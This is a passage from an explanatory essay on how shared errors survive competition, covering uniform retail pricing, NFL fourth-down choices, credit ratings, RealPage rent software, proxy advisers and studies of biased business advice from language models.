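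A small example shows what this can cost. A chain has one store in a rich suburb and one in a poorer town, and it pays $1 for each jar of coffee. At a price of p dollars, customers in the suburb buy 300 − 100p jars a week and those in the town buy 200 − 100p.

| | Price in the suburb | Price in the town | Jars sold | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best separate prices | $2.00 | $1.50 | 150 | $125.00 |
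| Best single price | $1.75 | $1.75 | 150 | $112.50 |

The single price costs the chain 10% of its profit on coffee. Customers in the town pay 25 cents more than they would under separate prices, and customers in the suburb pay 25 cents less. Poorer shoppers therefore bear part of the cost of uniform pricing, along with shareholders. If the town falls into a recession, the price there will hardly move, because the chain also sets it for the suburb.

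DellaVigna and Gentzkow used sales data to estimate how strongly customers in different stores respond to prices. They then calculated the most profitable prices and compared them with the actual ones. They estimated that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year. In an earlier draft, they estimated the loss at 7 to 9% of profits, according to a 2018 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Effects of Uniform Pricing by US Retail Chains*.

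A chain that began to set local prices should gain an advantage over its rivals, but the advantage might not be obvious. Its managers would first have to invest in better pricing, and the benefit would be spread thinly over thousands of products and many stores.

The benchmark may overstate what chains lose by pricing uniformly. Chains save on management when they don't set prices store by store, and if local pricing would cost more than $16 million a year to run, they are right to avoid it. They may also worry about their image if customers discover that the same jar costs more in the next town. A manager who wanted local prices might not know what to charge, since a store's sales vary from week to week for many reasons. If every chain adopted local pricing, they might also start price wars in towns where several of them compete, and the gain to one chain switching alone would then overstate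 the gain to all.

In support of the benchmark, DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that average prices differ between chains broadly as it predicts. The same demand estimates therefore predict a chain's general price level fairly well, but not the price differences between its own stores. Market selection could produce this pattern, since chains differ visibly in their general price level, while most of them share the habit of ignoring local differences. But the pattern could also arise without selection, if managers think carefully about their chain's overall price level and very little about prices at each store.

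Among several explanations, DellaVigna and Gentzkow emphasize managerial inertia, the tendency of managers to keep doing things the way they always have. In their data, most chains still charged nearly uniform prices, so there was no correction to explain. Their article could do for retail chains what the Arco engineers' article did for oil companies, since any chain can now read that it may be giving up millions. But a chain has less reason to respond when it is making healthy profits than when it has just strained its budget for two years.

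### Fourth down

American football provides a much cleaner test, because the rules are fixed and anyone can watch the decisions. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards, and if it succeeds, it gets another four. If the first three fall short, the coach can punt, which means kicking the ball away to push the opponents far back, or try a field goal, a kick between the posts worth three points. He can also "go for it" and use the fourth down to try for the remaining distance. If that fails, the opponents get the ball where it lies.

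Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used this decision to test the claim that competition makes firms maximise, which he traces to Alchian, Friedman and Becker, among others. He expected conditions in the National Football League (NFL) to favour the claim. Coaches earned about $3 million a year, and more than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs every year. Winning was worth a great deal to a team's owners. The decision came up often, and every coach could see what the others did.

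To build his benchmark, Romer estimated how many points each situation on the field is worth to the team with the ball. The difficulty is that most plays don't score. They only lead to another situation, which itself has a value. He therefore solved for all the values together, using the rule:

value of a situation = average of (net points scored before the next situation + value of the next situation)

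The value of the next situation counts as negative if the other team has the ball. Romer used 11,112 situations from the first quarters of 732 games played between 1998 and 2000. Early in a game, teams have little reason to care about anything except the average number of points, whereas a team that is two points behind with a minute left needs only a field goal.

One of his examples is a fourth down two yards from the opponents' goal line. A field goal is almost certain and gives three points, but the team must then kick the ball to its opponents, which is worth 0.6 points to them, so the net value is 2.4 points. A touchdown gives about seven points, or 6.4 after the kick, and the team has about a three in seven chance of scoring one. If it fails, the opponents get the ball so close to their own goal line that the position is worth about 1.5 points to the first team. Trying for the touchdown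 is therefore worth about 3/7 × 6.4 + 4/7 × 1.5, or 3.6 points, 1.2 more than kicking the field goal.

Romer's figures imply that a team should go for it here whenever its chance of a touchdown is above about 18%, and that doing so would raise its chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. Teams were in this position nine times in his data and kicked every time. He found that, across the whole field, coaches kicked far more often than they should have if they wanted to win.

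This bias did not reduce the teams' total wins, because every game still had a winner. If all 32 teams kick too often, an average team still wins half its games, just as somebody wins Alchian's race when all the runners loaf. A team could gain only if it changed and its opponents did not. *What was lost?*, which examined the seasons from 2004 to 2016, estimated that a better fourth-down strategy would have given a team about 0.4 extra wins a year. Spectators may have been worse off, if they prefer touchdowns to punts.

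An extra 0.4 wins a year is hard to notice. A season then had 16 games, and luck alone gives an evenly matched team's win total a standard deviation of about two. By the two-standard-error rule of thumb, an owner would need about 100 years of results to distinguish the gain from luck.

Coaches may also have kicked to protect themselves. *What was lost?* points out that people blame the coach when a fourth-down attempt fails but rarely when he kicks. It cites Owens and Roach (2017), who found that college coaches became more cautious on fourth down as they became more likely to lose their jobs. Romer had counted job insecurity among the reasons to expect coaches to make good decisions. If the college result also applies to professionals, that insecurity may instead have helped the bad decisions persist.

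Romer's benchmark has weaknesses too. Teams so rarely went for it that he had to estimate their chances from third-down plays, when the defence may behave differently. His values also describe average teams, whereas a coach knows how good his own players are and who is injured. Romer considered these and other objections and concluded that none changed his main result. *What was lost?* tried to meet some of these objections by matching each fourth down on which a team kicked with a similar one on which a team went for it, taking account of the score, the time left, the weather and the quality of both teams. It started with 13,172 plays on which a simple statistical guide recommended going for it, and teams had kicked on 71% of them.

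Teams did not change their behaviour for a long time after the result was published. Romer's paper had been online for about four years when a leading economics journal published it in 2006. The writer Michael Lewis complained on ESPN that professional football found it easier to resist a useful new idea than to rethink its old ones. *What was lost?* found no obvious change in how often teams followed the statistical guide between 2004 and 2016, even though the *New York Times* had built a tool that showed the public during games what the coach should do.

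Then teams changed quickly. Lethbridge Herald (2025) dates the change to the 2017 season, when Philadelphia won the championship with the help of aggressive fourth-down decisions. That year, teams with one yard to go on fourth down still went for it less than half the time. By October 2020, according to ProFootballTalk's *Fourth down conversions way up this year* (2020), they did so 69% of the time. Fox Sports put the figure at only 71% in 2024, but teams had become bolder in other situations. PFF's *Identifying the NFL’s most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* reports that the average team made a record 30.75 fourth-down attempts in the 2025 season, compared with 16.72 ten years earlier.

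It is hard to say how much of this came from the benchmark and how much from copying a champion. Coaches had had the right answer from statistical analysis for about 15 years, but a single championship may have persuaded more of them. Those who copied the champion were lucky, because one championship is weak evidence for any particular habit of the winning team. Competition probably helped once the change had begun, because teams that went for it won games at the expense of teams that still kicked.

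The change also helps test Romer's benchmark. If coaches had been right to kick, the extra attempts should have come in worse situations than the old ones, and the success rate should have fallen. Fox Sports reports that with one yard to go in the opponents' half, teams went for it 70% of the time in 2014 and 88% in 2024, while their success rate on these attempts rose from 64% to 72%. Punts from that position fell from 14 in the 2014 season to three in 2024. The higher success rate is not what one would expect if the old caution had been wise, although offences may simply have improved over those ten years.

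## Industries that relied on the same outside adviser

Football coaches came to share their caution without an outside adviser, but in some industries nearly all the competitors buy advice from the same few companies, so one error reaches all of them at once. American banks, landlords and fund managers have each relied on common advisers. How long they did so seems to have depended mostly on who bore the losses from the advisers' errors.

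### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into mortgage-backed securities and sold them to investors, who received the borrowers' repayments. Few investors could inspect the loans, so most relied on credit ratings, which grade a debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 report of a Senate investigation, three American agencies (Moody's, S&P and Fitch) issued about 98% of all ratings.

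Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. It also rated $736 billion of collateralized debt obligations, which repackage other securities, often mortgage-backed ones. It gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, more than half of those it rated.

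The bank that created a security chose and paid the agency that rated it, and wanted a high rating even though investors needed an accurate one. The three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly from rating complex securities, according to a 2010 statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* argues that accurate ratings would have put off buyers, slowed the business and reduced the agencies' profits. An agency that became stricter on its own would also have risked losing customers to the other two, so competition among the agencies probably protected the lenient ratings.

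The ratings depended on models of how many borrowers would default. A bank could get a triple-A rating for part of a bundle of risky loans by dividing the bundle into layers, with the bottom layer taking the first losses. Suppose the top layer loses money only if house prices slump in at least five of ten regions, and each region has a 10% chance of a slump. If the slumps are independent, the top layer has about a 1 in 600 chance of losing money. If prices in all ten regions rise and fall together, the chance is 1 in 10.

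The agencies' models were more elaborate than this, but they gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices and had little data on the newer, riskier kinds of loan. Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, told the commission that Moody's had believed in early 2007 that the securities it rated had sufficient protection against losses. S&P said that it had not foreseen the speed and extent of the housing downturn, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. But the Senate investigators found that analysts at both agencies had known about the increasing risks for years, so the bias was probably partly accidental and partly convenient for the agencies.

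A bank that trusted the ratings did well as long as house prices rose. Suppose two banks each have $4 billion of capital and hold $100 billion of securities, bought mostly with borrowed money. One buys triple-A mortgage securities that pay 0.5 percentage points more than its funding costs, earning $500 million a year. The other distrusts the ratings and buys government bonds that pay 0.1 points more than its funding costs, earning $100 million a year. If both keep their profits, the first has $6 billion of capital after four years and the second has $4.4 billion. If the mortgage securities then lose 7% of their value, the first bank loses $7 billion and becomes insolvent.

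The cautious bank was right, but its managers had to explain why it had earned a fifth as much as its rival for four years. If every other bank had bought mortgage securities, the cautious bank would have been the only one to fall behind. A banker who cared about his reputation was also safer being wrong along with everyone else, as in Scharfstein and Stein's model of herding.

The law made it harder to ignore the ratings. Rules required some banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets, and *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* lists this among the pressures on the agencies to inflate their ratings. A pension fund manager who doubted a security's triple-A rating could refuse to buy it, but the rules might not have let her buy a safer, unrated one instead.

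### Betting against the ratings

Some investors avoided the securities and also bet against them by buying credit default swaps, contracts in which the buyer pays a yearly fee and receives compensation if a security fails. The fees were low because so many people trusted the ratings.

Waiting for mortgage securities to fail was still expensive. Suppose a fund with $500 million buys insurance on $1 billion of these securities for 2% a year. It pays $20 million a year, or 4% of its money, until they fail. If they fail after three years, the fund has spent $60 million and could collect up to $1 billion. If its investors lose patience and withdraw after two years, it has spent $40 million and may get nothing back.

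Michael Burry, who managed the hedge fund Scion Capital, began buying these contracts in 2005. His fund lost money in 2006 while the stock market rose, and his investors demanded their money back. He refused to return the part he had committed to the bet, and the bet made large profits in 2007 and 2008. Another hedge fund manager, John Paulson, started later and had to wait only about a year. His funds made roughly $15 billion in 2007.

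These investors gained wealth at the expense of people who trusted the ratings, as a better-informed investor does in the coin market of Easley and colleagues. But each toss settles a bet in that market, while mortgage investors had to wait years for a single result. The bets against the ratings also did not warn everyone else. Each contract needed a seller, and sellers who believed the ratings, such as the insurance company AIG, treated the fees as easy money. The bets therefore increased the believers' eventual losses.

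### Downgrades and rescues

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's and S&P began downgrading hundreds and then thousands of mortgage-related securities in July 2007. Each had rated more than 10,000 mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007 alone. They eventually cut the vast majority of their triple-A ratings on mortgage securities to junk, the grade for debts with a high risk of default. In its final report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission calculated that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006.

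The Senate investigators concluded that the mass downgrades made the securities' prices plummet and helped start the crisis. S&P replied that its downgrades reflected the collapse in credit quality and did not cause it. Both could be partly right, because the loans were already going bad and many institutions had to sell a security once it lost its rating.

Borrowers' repayments provided an outside check on the ratings, but only after so many financial firms held the same securities that they were all in danger together. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, and the government rescued AIG the next day. In October, Congress authorised up to $700 billion to support the financial system, and the Treasury put capital into the largest banks.

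Better-run rivals did take some business from the firms that failed. JPMorgan Chase, which had avoided much of the trade in repackaged mortgages, took over the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, though it needed a Federal Reserve loan to do so. But cautious banks had not gradually displaced careless ones before the crash, and afterwards public money kept many careless ones in business.

The agencies outlasted several of the banks that had relied on them. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay about $1.4 billion to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $860 million. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, did little to stop issuers from paying for their own ratings, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Panel Credit Raters Triggered Financial Crisis*. The Senate investigators suggested that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC),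 which regulates American financial markets, rank the agencies by the accuracy of their past ratings. This would give investors an outside benchmark before the next crisis, but only for kinds of debt that had already been through a bad year.

### Rent-pricing software

Banks that trusted the ratings eventually lost money, but landlords who all set rents with the same software may profit from its errors, as the four firms did when they all overestimated their costs.

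RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends every day what landlords should charge for their available apartments. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimate that its products cover about 4.2 million apartments, roughly a fifth of American rentals in buildings with five or more apartments. They found that the 20 largest management companies had all adopted such software by 2019.

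RealPage's software estimates how sensitive tenants are to rent, partly from data that many landlords supply, and calculates the most profitable rent. The property manager then chooses whether to accept the recommended rents or review them. Managers are free to refuse, but they reportedly accept 80 to 90% of recommendations. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) describes Justice Department allegations that RealPage made refusing tedious by requiring a separate business reason for each floor plan, and that it pressed customers to switch on automatic acceptance.

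How much the software recommends depends heavily on one number, the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of tenants a landlord loses by raising the rent 1%. If it stays the same at every rent, the most profitable rent is:

rent = cost × elasticity ÷ (elasticity − 1)

Cost here means the lowest rent a landlord would accept rather than leave the apartment empty. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the typical building has an elasticity of about 3.26. If the cost is $1,000 a month, the best rent for a landlord acting alone is about $1,442. If the software uses 3.0 instead, it recommends $1,500, or 4% more.

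The software could arrive at the lower elasticity by design. A tenant who leaves one building over a rent increase may move into a building owned by another RealPage customer. If the software treats all its customers as a single landlord, it counts that tenant as kept. The lower elasticity could also be accidental. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that a crude statistical method, or a model that ignores how rivals respond, can make tenants look less sensitive to rent than they are. They had no access to the algorithm, so they could not tell which of these happened, if any did.

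A landlord gains little by correcting the recommendation if her competitors don't. In the example, a landlord who went back to $1,442 while everyone else charged $1,500 would raise her profit by only about 0.5%. Even that would require 14% more tenants, and a nearly full building has no room for them. Competition therefore puts almost no pressure on landlords to correct the recommendation, and tenants pay the higher rent.

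### How much the software raises rents

Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings that used pricing software between 2005 and 2019 with similar buildings that did not. During the 2008–2010 recession, the buildings with software charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments. During the later recovery, they charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. So at least part of the software's effect is to make rents follow the market faster, which can help tenants in a bad year.

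To test whether the software also coordinated rents as a cartel would, they estimated how tenants in ten cities choose where to live. From this they calculated the profit margin landlords would add if each set rents alone, and the margin if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each margin from actual rents gives two estimates of landlords' costs. If the theory behind an estimate is correct, unexplained changes in those costs should be unrelated to features of the local market that affect only margins, such as how many similar buildings compete nearby.

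Before RealPage bought its main competitor in 2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation both among RealPage's customers (test statistic 2.93) and among the competitor's (2.67), with values above 1.96 counting as significant. There was no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. After the purchase, the results did not distinguish full coordination from none, perhaps because RealPage kept running the two products separately.

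If users of the same software did maximise their joint profit, they charged about $25 a month more per apartment in 2019. Over 4.2 million apartments, this comes to about $105 million a month, or $1.3 billion a year. (The paper gives $1.5 billion, which does not follow from its monthly figure.) The Council of Economic Advisers, part of the White House, used a similar method and estimated the cost at $70 a month per apartment, or 4% of rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. It assumed that landlords coordinated, without testing whether they did, and had data only for whole metropolitan areas. Both estimates leave out rent increases by landlords without the software, who may also charge more when competing buildings do.

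In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues accept Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate, which they put at about 1.5% of rent, and argue that the apartment market is poorly suited to a cartel. American apartments were 94.3% full in February 2026. Nearly full buildings have hardly any room for one another's tenants, so their owners have little competition to suppress. Sharing data on empty apartments may even lower rents, because a landlord who knows that her rivals have many vacancies will cut her rent to compete. Better forecasts also give landlords less reason to hold an apartment empty in the hope of a richer tenant.

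These arguments come from models and computer simulations rather than records of rents, and two of the four authors have worked as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases. The point about full buildings is plausible, but it helps explain why the effect is small, not why there would be none. Full buildings also make inflated rents easier to sustain, since a landlord with no empty apartments cannot take tenants from rivals who overcharge. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) examines whether better information alone could explain the higher rents, but the work is still preliminary.

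It is also unclear whether the adviser benefits from recommending high rents. Calder-Wang and Kim cite the economist Joseph Harrington's argument that a software company should recommend competitive rents, because inflated ones would deter landlords from buying the product. However, the gains from coordinated rents grow as more landlords use the same software, so a company with most of the market, as RealPage has had since 2017, might keep its customers by recommending high rents.

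### The court cases

Renters began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022, and the Justice Department followed in August 2024. In announcing its lawsuit, the department quoted a RealPage executive telling a landlord that competitors' data could justify "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for the day". It also quoted a landlord who liked the product for using other subscribers' data and called this "classic price fixing". RealPage denies wrongdoing. In The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025), RealPage's lawyer argues that the use of such data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

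RealPage and the Justice Department agreed to settle in November 2025, without damages or an admission of guilt, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026. RealPage may train its software only on private data that is at least a year old. It may not model areas smaller than a state, and it must remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts, according to Real Estate News (2025). North Carolina's own case was still active after the approval (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*).

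In the renters' case, a Tennessee court gave final approval on October 15, 2026 to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and managers. According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, the companies deny wrongdoing, the court has not ruled on the allegations, and claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue. The settlements divide the money using estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, varying by local market. These figures come from a settled lawsuit, so they are weaker evidence than their precision suggests.

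The payment covers about seven years of rent but equals only about three and a half months of the overcharge that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for 2019. If their estimate is roughly right, the landlords as a group profited from using the software even after the settlements, though legal costs and further cases could change this.

Lawmakers have gone further than the courts. In July 2026, New Jersey became the fourth state to ban this kind of rent-setting, after California, New York and Connecticut, according to *New Jersey bans RealPage-style algorithmic rent-setting* (2026) by the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns against private equity firms. RealPage is challenging the New York ban in court. The pressure on the software came from renters, journalists, prosecutors and legislators, while rival landlords had little reason to complain about high rents.

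### Advice on how to vote

Shareholders vote on many company decisions, and those who do not attend the meeting vote by proxy. Large fund managers own shares in thousands of companies and cannot easily study every proposal, so many pay a proxy adviser to recommend how to vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate this business in the United States.

Buying the same voting advice as its rivals makes sense for a fund that competes on returns and fees. Suppose a fund owns 2% of a company, and a better vote on a proposal would add $1 million to the company's value. The research needed to find that vote costs $50,000, but the fund's clients receive only $20,000 of the gain. The rest goes to other shareholders, including the clients of rival funds. A fund that does the research therefore falls behind rivals that share the gain without paying for it.

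Since 2011, American companies have had to let shareholders vote on executives' pay. The vote does not bind the board, but boards dislike losing it. In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, Malenko and Shen (2016) used a cutoff in the guidelines of ISS, a proxy adviser, to measure how much its advice affects votes on pay. Companies just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, but ISS is more likely to oppose pay plans on one side of it. In 2010 and 2011, a negative recommendation cut support for a pay plan by about 25 percentage points.

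Companies have a reason to please proxy advisers they never hired. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2015), in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms*, found that a substantial number of companies changed their pay plans before the 2011 shareholder votes to match what the advisers were known to favour. When they did so, their share prices fell on average by a statistically significant amount. Investors seem to have thought the advisers' preferred plans were worse for shareholders.

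A fall in the share price is a helpful benchmark because it does not depend on what other companies pay their executives, but it has more than one possible cause. A sudden rewrite of the pay plan may also be a sign that the board expects to lose the vote, which is bad news whatever the new plan contains. Investors can also be wrong about pay.

Other evidence is more favorable to the advisers. In *Shareholder Votes*, Yonca Ertimur, Fabrizio Ferri and David Oesch examined 1,275 large and medium-sized companies in the same year. ISS opposed the pay plan at 11.3% of them and Glass Lewis at 21.7%, so the two must have disagreed about at least one company in ten. The study found that the advisers did not apply one formula to every company and that some shareholders did not follow them blindly. When companies changed their plans after a poor vote, their share prices did not react, which suggests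 that the advisers' preferences were at worst mildly harmful. This does not contradict the earlier result, because Larcker and colleagues looked at changes that companies made to avoid a bad recommendation.

A later review, the Manhattan Institute's *Proxy Advisory Firms*, concludes that the advisers' influence generally harms shareholders, except in contests for control of a company's board, where it helps them. Larcker co-wrote the review, so it is not independent confirmation. It also reports evidence that some advisers' business ties with the companies they judge influence their recommendations. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest.

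Competition can do little to punish a company for a poor pay plan. The plan's cost is small compared with the normal swings in a large company's profits, and the company's listed rivals face the same two advisers. Private companies don't hold shareholder votes on pay, so they could in principle gain an advantage, but no one has shown that they have won customers this way.

Reliance on the advisers' standard recommendations has nevertheless started to weaken. Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that from 2027 it would tailor its advice to each client's views instead of issuing a single house recommendation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review the rules for proxy advisers. JPMorgan Chase's asset management arm announced in January 2026 that it would replace outside proxy advisers with its own AI tool for its American votes. Political pressure, mainly over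 environmental and social proposals, probably contributed more to these changes than the evidence on pay did.

### Who gained and who paid

| Adviser | Who gained | Who paid | What weakened the reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agencies | The agencies, banks selling securities, and the few investors who bet against the ratings | Investors, failed banks and taxpayers | Mass defaults on the loans |
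| Rent-pricing software | RealPage and probably landlords, including some who did not use it | Tenants | Lawsuits and state bans |
| Proxy advisers | The advisers, and funds that saved on research | Shareholders, if the advice lowered share prices | Political pressure and large clients making their own decisions |

Only the mortgage investors lost enough to stop trusting the ratings, and their losses came from defaults rather than from competitors who had chosen better. For the tenants and shareholders, no event as clear as a default showed that the advice was wrong. Economists had to estimate what rents or share prices would have been without the advice, and they still disagree.

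The people who lost money could rarely change the adviser. Investors did not choose who rated the securities, and tenants have no say in what software a landlord uses. A fund manager can drop its proxy adviser, as JPMorgan did, but switching makes votes more independent only if the replacement makes different errors. If other fund managers build their own tools on the same few language models, they may again share an adviser, which would be harder to notice because each tool would carry a different firm's name.

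## Tests of the business advice that language models give

A fund that replaces its proxy adviser with a tool built on a language model exchanges the adviser's errors for the model's. Language models such as ChatGPT learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, and businesses now ask them about much more than shareholder votes. Their advice could give competing firms a shared bias if different models are biased in the same direction and managers follow the advice. Researchers have shown fairly clearly that the advice is biased, but they know much less about how often managers act on it.

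### Choosing the fashionable strategy

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, made language models choose between opposed business strategies. One choice was between differentiation, which means offering something special that customers will pay extra for, and cost leadership, which means selling an ordinary product more cheaply than anyone else. Other choices were whether to use technology to replace workers (automation) or to help them do their jobs (augmentation), and whether to prioritize long-term or short-term growth. The researchers ran 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*.

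*Technology & innovation*, a summary by the staffing firm Kelly Services, says that almost every model tested preferred differentiation, augmentation and long-term thinking, whatever the company's situation. Levina and her co-authors call this "trendslop", because the models seemed to pick whatever sounds good in current management talk.

Rewording the question or asking for pros and cons often made little difference to the bias, and ChatGPT sometimes recommended both strategies. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* found that even detailed descriptions of the company reduced the bias only modestly, and it advises managers to treat a mixed recommendation as a warning sign.

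A forced choice can make a slight preference look like a strong one. Suppose differentiation suits 60% of companies, and the question includes no details about the company. An adviser who always recommends differentiation will be right 60% of the time. One who recommends it in a random 60% of cases will be right only 52% of the time. Uniform answers to a question without such details are therefore weak evidence of a bias.

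The company descriptions make a better test, because a good adviser should recommend even an unfashionable strategy like cost leadership to the companies it suits. The descriptions changed the answers very little, which is more worrying. How worrying depends on how many of the companies suited cost leadership, and that is a matter of judgement.

A test of shopping advice shows how a forced choice can make a weak preference look strong. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands 100% of the time. But this dominance disappeared once a competitor's customer rating was higher by less than a tenth of a star. The preference for fashionable strategies seems stronger, since a full description of the company did not outweigh it.

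If firms did follow this advice, competition might correct it faster than it corrects surplus bread. Suppose 700 of the town's customers each buy a sourdough loaf every day at a higher price, and another 300 would each buy a plain loaf but won't pay extra for sourdough. A bakery makes 30 pence on a sourdough loaf and 20 pence on a plain one. If a language model advises all six bakeries to differentiate and they all switch to sourdough, each sells about 117 loaves and makes £35 a day. A bakery that went back to plain loaves would have 300 customers to itself and make £60 a day.

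A baker would almost certainly notice a gain of that size. As more firms adopt one strategy, the neglected one becomes more profitable. This effect does not limit the spread of the handbook's rule, because at a given price a baker who drops the rule saves the same 15 pence a loaf however many other bakers still follow it.

### AI at the top of the list

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested whether language models favour artificial intelligence. Its three experiments used the same 11 models, including 2026 versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

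In the first experiment, each model answered 100 questions about investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups with a ranked list of five recommendations. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list of start-up ideas, but in only 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists. The share of lists that included AI ranged from 57% for one model to 86% for another.

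Trabelsi and colleagues call this result "prominence" rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI belongs on such a list. An AI start-up may well be one of the five most promising kinds to found in 2026. All of their questions also asked for the current top, best or most promising options, and the paper cites research finding that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

The second experiment compared the models' pay estimates with the prevailing wage, which is the standard pay for a given kind of work. American employers must report it for a job when they want to hire certain foreign workers. Trabelsi and colleagues matched 1,002 records of AI jobs with 1,002 records of other jobs that had the same occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. All 11 models overestimated pay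 by more for the AI jobs.

They then took 495 matched pairs and swapped the job titles, leaving every other detail the same. This resembles the test in which Pager sent equally qualified applicants to the same employer. An AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10.2%, but in the records the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more.

However, the benchmark may be too low. Firms can pay more than the prevailing wage, so the benchmark may leave out any premium they pay for AI skills. If so, the models' estimates could be closer to what AI workers earn than the experiment suggests.

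The third experiment avoids this problem because it uses counts of degrees and other qualifications. Trabelsi and colleagues asked the models how many qualifications American college programmes had awarded in a given year. The models overestimated the number for AI programmes by 28% more than for similar computing programmes. The true gap could plausibly be between 13% and 46%, and about a third of the programmes had awarded no qualifications that year. But the bias was again in the same direction for every model.

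A manager who asks a model what to pay a new "machine learning analyst" may therefore offer more than she would for the same job under a plainer title. If all her competitors ask too, they will all overpay, and none will be at a disadvantage. The higher salaries will eventually appear in official records, making the models' estimates look accurate.

### Why a common preference may not be a mistake

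Advisers can agree because they are all correct. If six doctors tell a patient to stop smoking, their agreement is no reason to suspect a shared bias. Researchers need a benchmark independent of the advisers before they can call a shared preference an error.

Some tests deliberately have no single correct answer. *CCD-Bench* (2025) gave 17 popular models a choice between valid pieces of advice in the styles of different cultures. The median model chose Nordic-style advice, which is egalitarian and seeks consensus, about twice as often as expected by chance. Models rarely chose the Eastern European style, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so only 2.7% of the time. This pattern might serve a company in Warsaw badly, but someone would have to observe how its employees respond to the advice to find out.

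*AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares a language model's advice to households with a benchmark. The researchers asked a demographically balanced sample of people to write requests for advice on saving and investing, then gave these requests to the language model. They simulated the lives of people who followed its advice every year, and compared the results with the best plan according to an economic model of saving over a lifetime. This comparison can help tell whether a recommendation to save more than most people do is a mistake or an improvement. The answer is only as good as the economic model, which relies on assumptions about people's future earnings and how much they dislike risk.

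A researcher could test advice on spare bread in the same way, but it is much harder to calculate whether a company should choose differentiation or cost leadership. For questions like that, the most convincing benchmark is what happens to firms that take the advice.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Two competitors who use different models might still get the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using two public leaderboards. Helm provided the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard provided the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions. The paper compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers.

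When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had more options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. A manager who checks one model's answer against another's can therefore easily mistake a shared error for confirmation.

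More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, if both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimated rate of agreement rose from about 60% to 74%. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face questions, coming from the same company added about 7 points, while the same increase in both models' accuracy added about 5. Managers prefer accurate models, so they may end up with similar errors even if they buy from different companies.

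Some of this agreement may come from the questions. People are also drawn to wrong answers that are nearly right, and better models may choose these more often than absurd ones. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Later models are more accurate, which might make their errors even more alike, but a new test would be needed to find out.

Kim and colleagues also used 20 models to rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions. They rated some of the CV-job pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. For typical pairs of models, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Rating CVs is closer to a real business decision than taking a multiple-choice test, but the human ratings are a less certain benchmark. If the human raters overlooked something that all the models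 noticed, the models would appear to share an error when they were right.

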